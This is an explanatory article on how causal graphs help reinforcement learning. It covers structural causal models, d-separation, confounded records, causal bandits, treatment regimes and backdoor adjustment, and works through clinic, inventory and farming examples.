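# Causal graphs in reinforcement learning: what they do, what they require, and when an instrument serves better

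## What is a causal graph, and how is a sequential decision problem drawn as one?

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from smoking to cancer means that smoking may directly affect cancer, and a missing arrow means there is no direct effect. The arrows never form a loop, so the usual technical name is directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists draw these graphs to work out what an action would do, often when they only have a record of what other people did.

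Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by using the rewards that follow them. Each decision changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one, so the agent has to learn both the immediate and delayed effects of its actions. Researchers in this field use causal graphs to predict the result of a sequence of actions from old records, to reduce experimentation, and to decide which variables the agent needs to observe.

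Causal graphs and reinforcement learning developed separately. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first causal diagrams around 1920, and from the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed them into a general method for reasoning about interventions. In the same decade, the epidemiologist James Robins took up the sequential version of the problem, in which a doctor changes the treatment as the illness develops, the illness responds, and an analyst wants to know what a different course of treatment would have done. Reinforcement learning grew largely out of Richard Bellman's dynamic programming of the 1950s and mostly did not use causal graphs. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) brings these lines of work into one framework.

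*Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2021) notes that methods based on causal graphs (DAGs) require detailed knowledge of the causal links among states and actions, which can be hard to obtain in economic settings. The paper's own method instead needs an instrument, which is a variable that shifts the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and is unrelated to the unrecorded factors that influence both the action and the outcome. An analyst with imperfect data can therefore choose to supply either a causal graph of the problem or one well-understood instrument.

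### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each decision time t, the agent observes the state of its environment, Sₜ, takes an action, Aₜ, and receives a numerical reward, Rₜ. The environment then moves to a new state, Sₜ₊₁. In a clinic, the state might be a patient's test results, the action a choice of drug, and the reward the level of a biomarker that doctors want to raise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The rule may be random, giving each available action a probability.

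*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the most general environment, in which every new state and reward may depend on the entire history of states, actions and rewards. Most methods assume far less dependence on history. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action.

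Within an MDP, the Q-function measures how good an action is. Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | S₀ = s, A₀ = a]

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. It has a concrete reading: suppose that after each step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops. A γ of 0.9 then corresponds to an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten steps. For the best possible policy the Q-function, written Q⋆, satisfies Bellman's equation,

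Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q⋆(S′, a′)]

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and S′ is the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that has worked out Q⋆ only has to pick the action with the highest value in whatever state it meets.

The agent can learn these values in two settings. In online learning, it acts in the environment and sees what follows. In offline learning, it has only records of past decisions, made by another decision maker following a behaviour policy that the agent may not know. Both settings depend on the distribution of S′ given s and a in Bellman's equation. For the equation to guide decisions, this must be the distribution of next states when the agent itself sets the action to a. Records give the distribution of next states when someone else chose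 a, perhaps for reasons that also affected what happened next. Both distributions are usually written P(s′ | s, a).

### From mechanisms to arrows

A structural causal model fully specifies how the variables in a system get their values. It consists of the variables of interest, background factors from outside the model, a probability distribution over those factors, and one function per variable of interest. Each function computes its variable from other variables and background factors. The model generates a case by drawing the background factors at random and then running the functions in order.

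Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a clinic that has two treatments for a chronic disease. The background factor U is the patient's age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and spread evenly over that range. X is the treatment and Y is recovery, and the functions are:

- X = 1 if U is under 0.8, and X = 0 otherwise;
- Y = 1 (the patient recovers) if U is under 0.4 − ΔX, and Y = 0 otherwise.

The physicians give treatment 1 to everyone except the oldest fifth. Younger patients recover more easily, and treatment 1 lowers the age limit for recovery by Δ, which is between 0 and 0.4.

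The causal graph of such a model has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's function. If two variables' functions share a background factor, or if their background factors are correlated, a two-headed arrow joins the variables. This is the standard mark for a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the action and a later state or reward. If a clinic does not record ages, its graph has X → Y and X ↔ Y. If it does record them, age becomes a variable U, and the arrows U → X and U → Y replace the two-headed arrow.

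A causal graph omits most of the model. Changing the minus sign in the recovery function to a plus makes treatment 1 the better one but leaves the graph unchanged. An arrow allows for an effect but doesn't guarantee one, since a function may ignore one of its inputs. Leaving out an arrow, however, is a definite claim that one variable does not directly affect another, or that no hidden factor connects them. Including every possible arrow avoids the risk of making a false claim of this kind, but it makes the graph nearly useless.

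An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow that points into X, including two-headed arrows, and keeps the arrows that leave X. An agent's policy works the same way, with a decision rule in place of the constant. The idea is older than the graphs; Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

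A graph without two-headed arrows can be defined equivalently in terms of probabilities. Each variable has one term, the probability of its value given the values of its direct causes, and the joint probability of all the variables is the product of these terms. Intervening on X deletes the term for X from the product. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) uses this definition to show that, given the values of all the direct causes of an action, the effect of the action equals an ordinary conditional probability.

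### Reading independence off the graph

A rule called d-separation lets an analyst use the arrows in a causal graph to work out which variables to expect to be statistically related. Two variables can be related even if neither affects the other, and two variables that both affect a third can still be unrelated. The rule is based on the ways arrows can connect three variables in a row.

In a **chain**, A → B → C, B is a mediator. For example, a drug changes blood pressure, which changes the risk of a stroke. The drug and stroke are related overall, but not among patients with the same blood pressure, provided that the drug affects stroke risk in no other way.

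In a **fork**, A ← B → C, the variable B is a common cause of A and C. If age affects both who gets a drug and who recovers, then drug and recovery are related even when the drug does nothing. Comparing patients of the same age removes the relation.

The **collider**, A → B ← C, behaves the opposite way. A and C are initially unrelated, and holding B fixed creates a relation between them. For example, someone tosses two fair coins and rings a bell if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but among the tosses where the bell rang, the second coin has a two in three chance of being heads, and is certain to be heads if the first is tails. Learning about a consequence of the collider, such as a neighbour's complaint about the bell, has a similar effect. This matters for medical records that include only patients who came back to the clinic. If both the treatment and the severity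 of the illness influence who returns, the two will be related in the records even if the doctors assigned the treatment by lottery.

A set of variables Z blocks a path between two variables if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If any path stays open, X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution.

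*Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) notes that d-separation is defined on the graph alone and that a separate theorem connects it to probabilities. In *On the Logic of Causal Models* (a 1988 conference paper, posted online in 2013), Geiger and Pearl showed that no other graphical criterion uncovers more valid independences. *Theory-independent limits on correlations from generalised Bayesian networks* (2014) restates the result to say that every robust independence, meaning one that does not depend on a numerical coincidence, comes from d-separation.

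This gives a partial test of a graph against data. Suppose an analyst believes that treatment X and recovery Y have one common cause, Z, and that the treatment works only through a mediator, W. The graph is X ← Z → Y together with X → W → Y, and it implies that X and Y are independent once Z and W are both fixed. If they are still dependent in the data, the graph is wrong. The graph for the clinic without recorded ages can't be tested this way, because it has both possible connections between X and Y and would fit any table of treatments and recoveries.

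### Why the clinic's records favour the wrong treatment

When Δ is 0.2, patients younger than 0.4 recover under treatment 0, and patients younger than 0.2 recover under treatment 1. Treatment 0 is better because nobody does worse on it and patients between 0.2 and 0.4 recover only with it.

An analyst who has the treatments and outcomes but not the ages would wrongly conclude that treatment 1 works better. In the records, the patients who received treatment 0 are all older than 0.8, and none of them recovers. Those who received treatment 1 are aged 0 to 0.8, and the quarter of them under 0.2 recover. Intervening gives the treatment to patients of every age, so 40% would recover with treatment 0 (those under 0.4) and 20% with treatment 1 (those under 0.2).

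| | Recovery in the records | Recovery under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 25% | 20% |

Including age (U) in the graph explains the reversal. Two paths connect treatment and recovery: the direct arrow X → Y and the fork X ← U → Y. The direct arrow represents the harm that treatment 1 does. The fork represents the association that arises because treatment 1 goes to younger people, who recover more often anyway. In these records, that association outweighs the harm. Intervening on treatment deletes the arrow U → X, which removes the fork and leaves only the treatment's effect. The physicians reserve the better treatment for patients whom neither treatment would cure. Even a lottery that kept the physicians' proportions, with 80% of patients on treatment 1, would raise recovery from 20% to 24%.

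When age is unrecorded, the records and the graph together do not determine which treatment is better, however many records there are. Imagine a second clinic where the choice of treatment has no effect and only patients with an age below 0.2 recover, as all of them do. If its physicians follow the same age rule, its records match the original clinic's patient for patient, and the same graph fits both. Yet intervening in the second clinic gives 20% recovery under either treatment.

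Recording age would remove the hidden confounder and the two-headed arrow, but that still would not be enough to estimate the treatment's effect here. No physician in this clinic ever gives treatment 0 to a patient under 0.8, so the file contains no data on how such a patient would respond to it. Methods that estimate effects from records need both a correct graph and some variation in how decision makers treated similar patients.

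### Bandits, MDPs and partially observed problems

The clinic is a multi-armed bandit, the simplest decision problem in reinforcement learning. For each patient, the agent chooses one of several actions and receives one reward, and the choice does not affect later patients. The other standard problems add variables and arrows to this graph.

| Problem | Arrows in the graph | What the missing arrows claim |
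|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Aₜ → Rₜ | Nothing carries over from one decision to the next |
| Contextual bandit | Sₜ → Aₜ, Sₜ → Rₜ, Aₜ → Rₜ | Actions do not influence later states |
| MDP | The contextual bandit's arrows, plus Sₜ → Sₜ₊₁ and Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ | Earlier states and actions influence Sₜ₊₁ only through Sₜ and Aₜ |
| Partially observed MDP | The MDP's arrows into states and rewards, plus Sₜ → Oₜ; past observations and actions point into Aₜ | The agent sees Oₜ and never Sₜ itself |

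An MDP's graph has an arrow from the action Aₜ to the next state Sₜ₊₁, which a contextual bandit's graph lacks. Suppose an advertiser picks a banner for each visitor to a website. If the visitors are strangers who arrive independently, today's banner doesn't affect who comes tomorrow, and a contextual bandit is enough. If the same people return, and an annoying banner drives some of them away, the graph needs the arrow and the advertiser has to plan ahead.

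For an MDP without hidden confounders, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is a product of terms. Some describe the environment, such as P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the others describe the policy. Replacing one policy with another changes only the policy terms. This is the do-operator applied to a sequence, and it is why an agent may be able to learn about one policy from data that another produced.

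Calling a decision problem Markov makes a causal claim. In the general environment that Gazi and colleagues describe, the tenth state may depend on all nine earlier states, nine actions and nine rewards, so the graph has 27 arrows into S₁₀. The graph of an MDP has only two, from S₉ and A₉, because an MDP assumes that the other 25 direct effects do not exist. The statistical Markov property then follows by d-separation, since conditioning on S₉ and A₉ blocks every path from the earlier history to S₁₀.

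A process can easily be mistaken for Markov. Suppose a drug stays in the body for two periods but the state records only today's symptoms. Then an arrow runs from Aₜ to Sₜ₊₂, bypassing Sₜ₊₁ and Aₜ₊₁, so the recorded process is not Markov. A two-stage example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much this mistake can matter. The patient's initial condition is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the outcome is good only if the second treatment is the opposite of that condition. A policy based only on the patient's current condition succeeds half the time, whereas one based on the initial condition always succeeds.

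The standard fix is to add the missing information to the state. If the state includes the last dose as well as the symptoms, the arrow no longer skips anything. Taken far enough, this always works, because an agent can treat the entire history as its state, but that state grows with every step and soon becomes too large to learn from. How much of the history can safely be left out depends, again, on which arrows are missing.

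In a partially observed MDP, the underlying states are Markov but the observations are not. The hidden states connect an old observation to a future one through the path Oₜ₋₁ ← Sₜ₋₁ → Sₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Oₜ₊₁. Conditioning on Oₜ does not block this path, because Oₜ is an effect of Sₜ and does not lie on the path. Old observations therefore stay informative, and a good policy has to use them.

### Records that are Markov and still mislead

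Even when the Markov property holds, the problem in the clinic example can remain. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a small inventory model in which each day's stock, manager's order and profit are each 0 or 1. A hidden factor, which stands for operating errors, equals 1 on 90% of days. On those days the manager's order is the opposite of the stock; otherwise it matches the stock. A price shock equals 1 on 10% of days. The profit is 1 when an odd number of the stock, the order, the hidden factor and the price shock equal 1. The hidden factor affects the order, the profit and the next day's stock, so two-headed arrows connect these three in the graph.

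This is a confounded MDP because its records come from a decision maker who reacted to something the records leave out. The manager's orders reflect the hidden factor, so stock, order and hidden factor together always contribute an even number of ones. The average recorded profit is therefore 0.1 for every combination of stock and order, and an agent that fitted an MDP to the records would find every ordering rule equally good. If the agent instead placed the orders itself and always matched the order to the stock, profit would depend only on the hidden factor and the price shock. It would be 1 when exactly one of them equals 1, which happens on 82% of days. With γ at 0.9, the total discounted profit would be 8.2, compared with 1 for the manager.

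The Markov property holds both in the manager's records and under the agent's policy. It concerns arrows from the distant past, while the confounding comes from a two-headed arrow within a single day. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any model with this confounded graph, another has the same graph, recorded transitions and average rewards but different action effects, so the two models cannot be told apart by collecting more data of the same kind. An agent that sets the orders itself is in a better position, because its choice replaces the manager's and removes every arrowhead that pointed into the order.

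## If an agent can experiment, does it need a causal graph?

An agent that chooses its own actions can usually learn their effects without a causal graph, but it may need a great many trials. A graph can reduce that number because it implies which trials are informative about which actions, and which actions are not worth trying.

### Why an agent's own experience is causal

In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Oliver Schulte and Pascal Poupart make the case against needing a graph. A reward comes after the action and so cannot have caused it, which means that any association between them other than the action's effect must come from a common cause. In online learning, everything that influences the agent's choice does so through the agent's own inputs: its current observation, its memory of earlier ones, and perhaps a random number that has no bearing on the reward. Comparing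 occasions with the same inputs therefore removes any association due to a common cause. What remains is the action's effect, which the agent can estimate by counting how often each reward followed each action on those occasions.

The example is a player in a sport like hockey. The player is healthy half the time, close to the goal half the time, and facing an injured goalkeeper half the time, all independently. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and close to the goal and the goalkeeper is injured.

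A player who learns from experience knows whether they were healthy. When a healthy player shoots from close to the goal, the shot scores with probability 1/2, whether the player chose to shoot or was told to. A coach whose match data leave out the players' health also finds that half of all shots from close range score. But if the coach told every player near the goal to shoot, half of those players would already be injured, and only a quarter of the shots would score.

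Schulte and Poupart call the condition that separates these cases observation-equivalence, which means that the policy that produced the data and the policy the agent is learning use the same observations. Online learning meets this condition, even if the agent sometimes explores at random or reuses data from earlier versions of its own policy. Some offline learning meets it too. For example, AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, first learned from records of games between masters, and both the masters and the program could see the whole board.

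The argument depends on conditioning on every direct cause of the action, so an agent can lose the guarantee by keeping incomplete records. If its policy responds to a full camera image but its log keeps only a short summary, anything the summary omits becomes a hidden confounder for a later version that learns from the log.

Experimenting also does not answer questions asked in hindsight. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half. If a patient took it and recovered, she would have recovered anyway under the first explanation but not under the second. No number of trials can distinguish the two, because both predict the same recovery rates. An agent can choose its next action from those rates alone, without a structural causal model. Schulte and Poupart conclude that hindsight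 questions do need one, even in online learning.

An agent can also go wrong by ignoring an observation about itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2015 example of a casino with two machines, where hidden factors influence both which machine a gambler is drawn to and the payout. Suppose each machine pays out 10% of the time to gamblers drawn to it and 50% of the time to those drawn to the other, and the two groups are equally large. An experiment that assigns machines at random would correctly show that both pay out 30% of the time on average, but a gambler who always plays the machine they are not drawn to wins 50% of the time.

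Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each action with the current probability that it is the best one, cannot find this policy if it tracks only machines and payouts. It loses 0.2 per round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. To find the policy, the agent must record the inclination before acting and keep a separate estimate for each pair of inclination and action. The initial failure is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's argument, because the agent's estimates of the average effects were correct even without the inclination. The case matters most where a program advises a person and can ask what the person was about to do.

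### How one trial can inform several actions

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) describes a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each factor is either high or low, and the farmer can control at most one per season. This gives the farmer seven options: do nothing, or set one of the three factors high or low. A standard bandit algorithm would treat these as seven unrelated actions and try each many times.

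The graph has an arrow from each factor to the crop and no other arrows. Because the factors and the crop have no common causes, the average yield in seasons that happened to be wet equals the average yield that irrigation would produce. If the farmer leaves everything alone and the season turns out warm, nutrient-rich and dry, that one season serves as a trial of three actions: heating, fertilising and covering the field.

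Observation works poorly for values that rarely occur naturally. If the field is almost never dry, the farmer has to cover it to learn what dryness does. The algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues therefore spends half of its T rounds only observing, and divides the other half among the actions that rarely occurred. The difficulty of the problem depends on a number m. To define it, let qᵢ be the probability that factor i is high when nobody intervenes. Factor i is unbalanced at level τ if qᵢ or 1 − qᵢ is below 1/τ. Then m is the smallest τ, from 2 upwards, for which at most τ factors are unbalanced. If every factor is high half the time, m is 2. If no factor is ever high, m equals the number of factors, N.

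They measure performance by simple regret, the gap between the expected reward of the best action and that of the action the agent recommends after T rounds. This measure excludes losses during the experiment, which suits an experiment with a fixed number of rounds. They prove that their algorithm's simple regret is of order √(m/T), up to a logarithmic factor, and that no algorithm can improve on √(m/T) in the worst case. Without the graph, the corresponding figure is √(N/T). For 50 balanced factors (N = 50, m = 2), the graph reduces the bound by a factor of √(50/2), or five, so the agent needs about one twenty-fifth as many rounds for the same accuracy.

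The simulations, with 10,000 runs per setting, agree with the theory when m is small. When m is close to N, a standard algorithm does better because it stops trying poor actions as it goes, while the causal algorithm doesn't use rewards to decide what to try.

In a more general graph, factors affect one another, so an agent can learn about one by testing another. Suppose N variables form a chain in which each copies the one before, the first is normally 0, and the last affects the reward. An agent that only watches the system learns nothing about what happens when a variable equals 1. If it sets the first variable to 1, they all become 1, so a single trial gives it information about N different actions.

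To use such information, Lattimore and colleagues reweight each trial. The reward counts towards the estimate for action a with weight

P(observed values of the reward's direct causes | a) / Q(the same values)

where Q is their probability under the mix of actions that the agent actually tries. If fertiliser makes rich soil 90% likely and the mix makes it 45% likely, a harvest from rich soil counts double towards the estimate for fertiliser. The method requires the agent to know in advance how every action affects the reward's direct causes, which Lattimore and colleagues call "a somewhat limiting assumption".

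Later algorithms extend this sharing to repeated decisions in which rewards count from the start. In *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026), the agent estimates how each variable responds to its direct causes, so data from one intervention update the predictions for others that rely on the same mechanism. The paper proves that Thompson sampling's average regret per round shrinks towards zero in this setting. The proof does not quantify the benefit of sharing, which varies by problem. The evidence for a benefit comes from synthetic tasks without hidden confounders.

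### Which variables are worth setting

An agent that can set several variables also has to decide which to leave alone. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) shows that setting all of them at once can permanently rule out the best policy.

Apart from a little added noise, the functions in one of their examples fit this story. A clinic prints one of two order forms, Z. A doctor fills in the form, which determines the drug, X. The patient has an unrecorded feature, U, that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and recovers if the drug matches it. The doctor can see U and tries to order the matching drug. With form 0 the patient gets the intended drug, but form 1 has its boxes swapped, so the patient gets the other one. The graph is Z → X → Y with X ↔ Y, where Y is recovery. This is the standard graph for an instrument, which here is the form.

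The clinic's manager can do nothing, fix the form (two ways), fix the drug (two ways), or fix both (four ways). That makes nine options, which bandit researchers call arms. The graph alone eliminates five:

- Once the manager fixes the drug, the form has no further effect. The four arms that fix both duplicate the two that fix only the drug.
- If the manager does nothing, the clinic uses some mixture of the two forms. The recovery rate is then a weighted average of the rates under each form, so fixing the better form does at least as well. This step relies on the absence of a hidden confounder between form and recovery.

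The remaining four arms all need testing. In the story, form 0 cures everyone, while either fixed drug cures only half the patients, because the manager cannot see the feature that the doctor sees. In another model with the same graph, the reward is the sum of X, U and an independent coin toss. Fixing X at 1 then earns an average of 2, compared with 1.5 for the better form.

Lee and Bareinboim simulated a problem with this graph 300 times, using Thompson sampling on four different sets of arms. Fixing Z at 0 was the best arm.

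| Arms available to the agent | Number of arms | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Best arm chosen at round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that the graph leaves | 4 | 16.1 | 98.7% |
| Those left after removing duplicates only | 5 | 21.4 | 99.0% |
| Every combination, including doing nothing | 9 | 42.9 | 93.3% |
| Z and X always fixed together | 4 | 272.1 | 0% |

An agent that always fixes both variables never tries the best arm, no matter how much data it collects. An agent that tries all nine arms eventually finds the best one without a graph, but it loses reward while testing eight inferior arms, compared with three if it used the graph. In a simulated problem with five binary variables, using the graph reduced the number of arms from 243 to 16 and regret after 10,000 rounds from 1,469 to 91.

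Lee and Bareinboim call a set of variables a possibly-optimal minimal intervention set if it contains nothing redundant and if, in at least one model that fits the graph, setting its variables beats every other non-redundant choice. They prove that their algorithm finds all such sets and no others. If no hidden confounder connects the reward with any of its direct or indirect causes, the only such set is the reward's direct causes. With confounders, other sets can also be best, because an intervention can remove a useful response to information that the agent lacks, as when the manager overrides the doctor.

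Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) allows for variables that nobody can set directly, such as a patient's weight. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) covers interventions that respond to other observed variables. Responding in this way can make it worthwhile to set a variable that would otherwise be an inferior choice. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) treats several rewards and allows randomised interventions. It proves that an agent can ignore some sets of variables because every randomised intervention on them has an equivalent on another set.

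### Dropping irrelevant history from treatment sequences

In a bandit problem, the graph reduces the number of arms the agent has to consider. When the agent makes decisions in sequence, the graph can also reduce how much of the history it has to consider at each one.

*Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2020) studies a physician who treats each patient in several stages and may use everything known about the patient so far. The process need not be Markov. Without a graph, every learning algorithm has some environments in which its regret after T patients is at least of order √(|D|T), where |D| is the number of joint values that the treatments and covariates (the patient's recorded characteristics and test results) can take.

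The square root arises because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If every combination of values can behave differently, the agent has about T/|D| observations of each, so its typical error per patient is around √(|D|/T). Over T patients, that adds up to roughly T × √(|D|/T) = √(|D|T).

With k binary variables, |D| is 2ᵏ. Removing one variable halves |D| and divides the bound by √2, a reduction of about 29%. The table shows the effect for a million patients with outcomes between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

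| Binary variables that matter | Joint values | Regret bound | Bound per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024,000 | 1.02 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 512,000 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32,000 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the bound on average loss after a million patients guarantees nothing, because it is at least 1 per patient and an agent cannot lose more than that. If the graph shows that only ten of the variables matter, the average loss is at most about 3% of the outcome's range.

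Zhang and Bareinboim's procedure starts with the last treatment and works backwards. It drops an item of history from a treatment's decision rule if d-separation shows that the item is unrelated to the outcome once the treatment and the rest of the history are fixed. It then drops any treatment with no path of arrows to the outcome. In their first example, a physician gives treatment X₁, sees a test result S₁ and gives treatment X₂, and only X₂ affects the outcome. The procedure removes S₁ and then X₁ from the rule for X₂, and finally removes X₁ as a treatment. If all the variables are binary, this reduces 32 deterministic policies to two. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the order of removal does not change the result.

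The graph can help even if every item of history matters to the decisions. In a second example, the patient's initial condition S₁ is relevant to both treatments, but the later test result S₂ depends on the first treatment and not on S₁. The agent can therefore pool data from patients with different initial conditions to learn how the first treatment changes the test result. This removes S₁ from the joint values counted in the regret bound, which falls by a factor of √2 if S₁ is binary and by a factor of ten if S₁ is a score with 100 levels.

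Zhang and Bareinboim tested their algorithms on simulated patients from two published decision models, one for lung cancer and one for shortness of breath. In the lung cancer model, the physician decides whether to order a further test after a scan and then chooses between surgery and radiotherapy. Algorithms that used the causal graph converged faster than an earlier algorithm that did not. Adding two million simulated records with some covariates hidden helped further, although the records could only narrow the range of possible effects. Using these records, one of the new algorithms found the best policy after about 500 patients, while the earlier algorithm needed more than 4,000 with the same kind of records.

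### Many actions, few mediators

A graph can also simplify an MDP with very many actions. *Causal Markov Decision Processes* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) gives the example of a company that sends marketing emails and can vary the product, wording, time of day and other features. These features influence purchases and the customer's later loyalty only through a few mediators, such as interest in the product and whether anything is in the shopping basket.

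If there are N features with k settings each, the number of actions A is kᴺ. If there are n mediators with k values each, they have Z = kⁿ joint values. The agent can learn what follows from each state and each combination of mediator values, then calculate the value of an action by averaging:

Q(s, a) = Σ over z of P(z | s, a) × q(s, z)

Here q(s, z) is the expected future reward in state s when the mediators take the values z. If two emails arouse the same interest, the agent learns about the same q from either one, so it doesn't have to try every email.

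For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the best standard guarantee is regret of order √(HSAT) after T steps in total. Lu and colleagues prove a bound of order HS√(ZT), which does not depend on the number of actions. They state that their algorithm outperforms standard ones whenever Z is at most A, but the new bound is smaller only if A exceeds H × S × Z. With ten binary features and three binary mediators, A is 1,024 and Z is 8. For episodes of five steps and ten states, H × S × Z is 400, so the new guarantee is better. With 50 states it is 2,000, so the standard guarantee is better.

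The causal algorithm may do better than its bound. In one simulation with at most 64 actions, eight mediator combinations and five-step episodes, it had lower regret than the standard algorithm even though A was well below H × S × Z. In another, adding actions raised the standard algorithm's regret but left the causal algorithm's about the same. Lu and colleagues also give a version for states with many parts, such as a patient's organs, where each part depends on only a few others. This version removes most of the dependence on S if someone knows which parts affect which.

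### What the agent has to know first

In each of these proofs, the agent needs fewer trials because it has prior knowledge. The table gives the order of regret, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The first row shows simple regret and the others show cumulative regret.

| Problem | Without the graph | With the graph | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| N independent binary causes of a reward | √(N/T) | √(m/T) | The graph |
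| Zhang and Bareinboim's second example, with binary variables | √(8T) | √(4T) | The graph, and the expected outcome of each history |
| MDP whose actions work through mediators | √(HSAT) | HS√(ZT) | The mediators, and their probabilities for every state and action |

Zhang and Bareinboim assume the expected outcomes in the second row for simplicity, and note that their method extends to learning them. The last requirement is much more demanding. The email company doesn't need to know every arrow between its variables, but it must already know how likely each email is to interest each type of customer. Lu and colleagues, who titled the 2022 version of their paper *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Prior Causal Knowledge*, leave learning these probabilities to future work.

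For bandits, *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) removes this kind of requirement. The agent uses its own trials to estimate how actions affect the intermediate variables and how those variables affect the reward. The guarantee holds even if a hidden confounder affects both the action variable and the reward, because intervening stops the confounder from influencing the action. The agent must still observe intermediate variables that carry the action's whole effect on the reward.

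An incomplete graph can also be useful. *Exploiting Causal Representations in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that starts with a partial graph of known dependencies and uses it as a prior for learning the rest. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) gives regret bounds for an agent that does not know which variables directly affect the reward.

The evidence for these savings comes from proofs and simulations. Lattimore, Lee, Zhang, Lu and their colleagues used no field data in their experiments, and they always gave the agent a graph that was correct by construction. For HeartSteps, a real mobile health trial, experts had to draw the graph with no known model to check it against.

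## How does a graph turn past records into the effect of a sequence of actions?

An agent that cannot experiment has to estimate the effects of its actions from records of someone else's decisions. A causal graph shows whether the records are enough to do this and, if so, which averages to compute. In the inventory model from Bareinboim and colleagues, the obvious average gives the wrong answer, and the model's equations show why.

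### Recomputing the inventory example

Write Sₜ for the stock, Aₜ for the manager's order, Rₜ for the profit, Uₜ for the operating error (1 on 90% of days) and Wₜ for the price shock (1 on 10% of days). The full model also has a demand shock, Dₜ, which equals 1 on 10% of days and affects only the next day's stock. The three hidden factors are independent. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and "or" gives 1 if at least one is. The structural equations are:

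- Aₜ = Sₜ ⊕ Uₜ
- Rₜ = Sₜ ⊕ Aₜ ⊕ Uₜ ⊕ Wₜ
- Sₜ₊₁ = (Sₜ or Aₜ) ⊕ Uₜ ⊕ Dₜ

The manager's ordering rule makes Sₜ ⊕ Aₜ equal Uₜ in every record. These two terms cancel in the profit equation, leaving Rₜ = Wₜ, so recorded profit averages 0.1 whatever the stock and order.

An agent that sets Aₜ = Sₜ replaces the manager's rule. Sₜ ⊕ Aₜ is then 0, so Rₜ = Uₜ ⊕ Wₜ, which equals 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent orders the opposite of the stock, the average reward is 0.18. The same substitutions in the last equation give the next day's stock.

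| Stock, order | Mean profit in the records | Mean profit under intervention | Chance that next stock is 1, in the records | Chance that next stock is 1, under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the true Q-values are 8.2 for an order that matches the stock and 0.18 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.56 for one that does not. An agent that trusted the records would calculate 1 for every state and action. (Bareinboim and colleagues print 9 here, which does not follow from a daily profit of 0.1.)

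The records are misleading because the manager matches the order to the stock only on days without an operating error, which are 10% of days, while an agent that always matched them would also do so on the other 90%. If the store had logged the errors, and the manager had occasionally departed from the usual rule at random, the agent could calculate the average profit from matching for each type of day. That average is 0.9 on days with an error and 0.1 on days without one. Weighting the two averages by how common each type of day is gives the correct average profit from always matching, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

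### Backdoor adjustment

This calculation is a backdoor adjustment. A backdoor path from an action X to an outcome Y is a path that starts with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. An open backdoor path creates an association between X and Y that is not an effect of X. A set of recorded variables Z meets the backdoor criterion if it blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that X affects. In that case,

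P(y | do(x)) = Σ over z of P(y | x, z) P(z)

The plain average in the records is almost the same:

P(y | x) = Σ over z of P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The plain average weights each value of z by how common it is among cases that received x, while the adjusted average uses how common it is among all cases. As in the clinic example, the records must also contain every relevant combination of x and z, a condition called positivity. The inventory manager's strict rule violates this condition, so the calculation needed the random departures from it.

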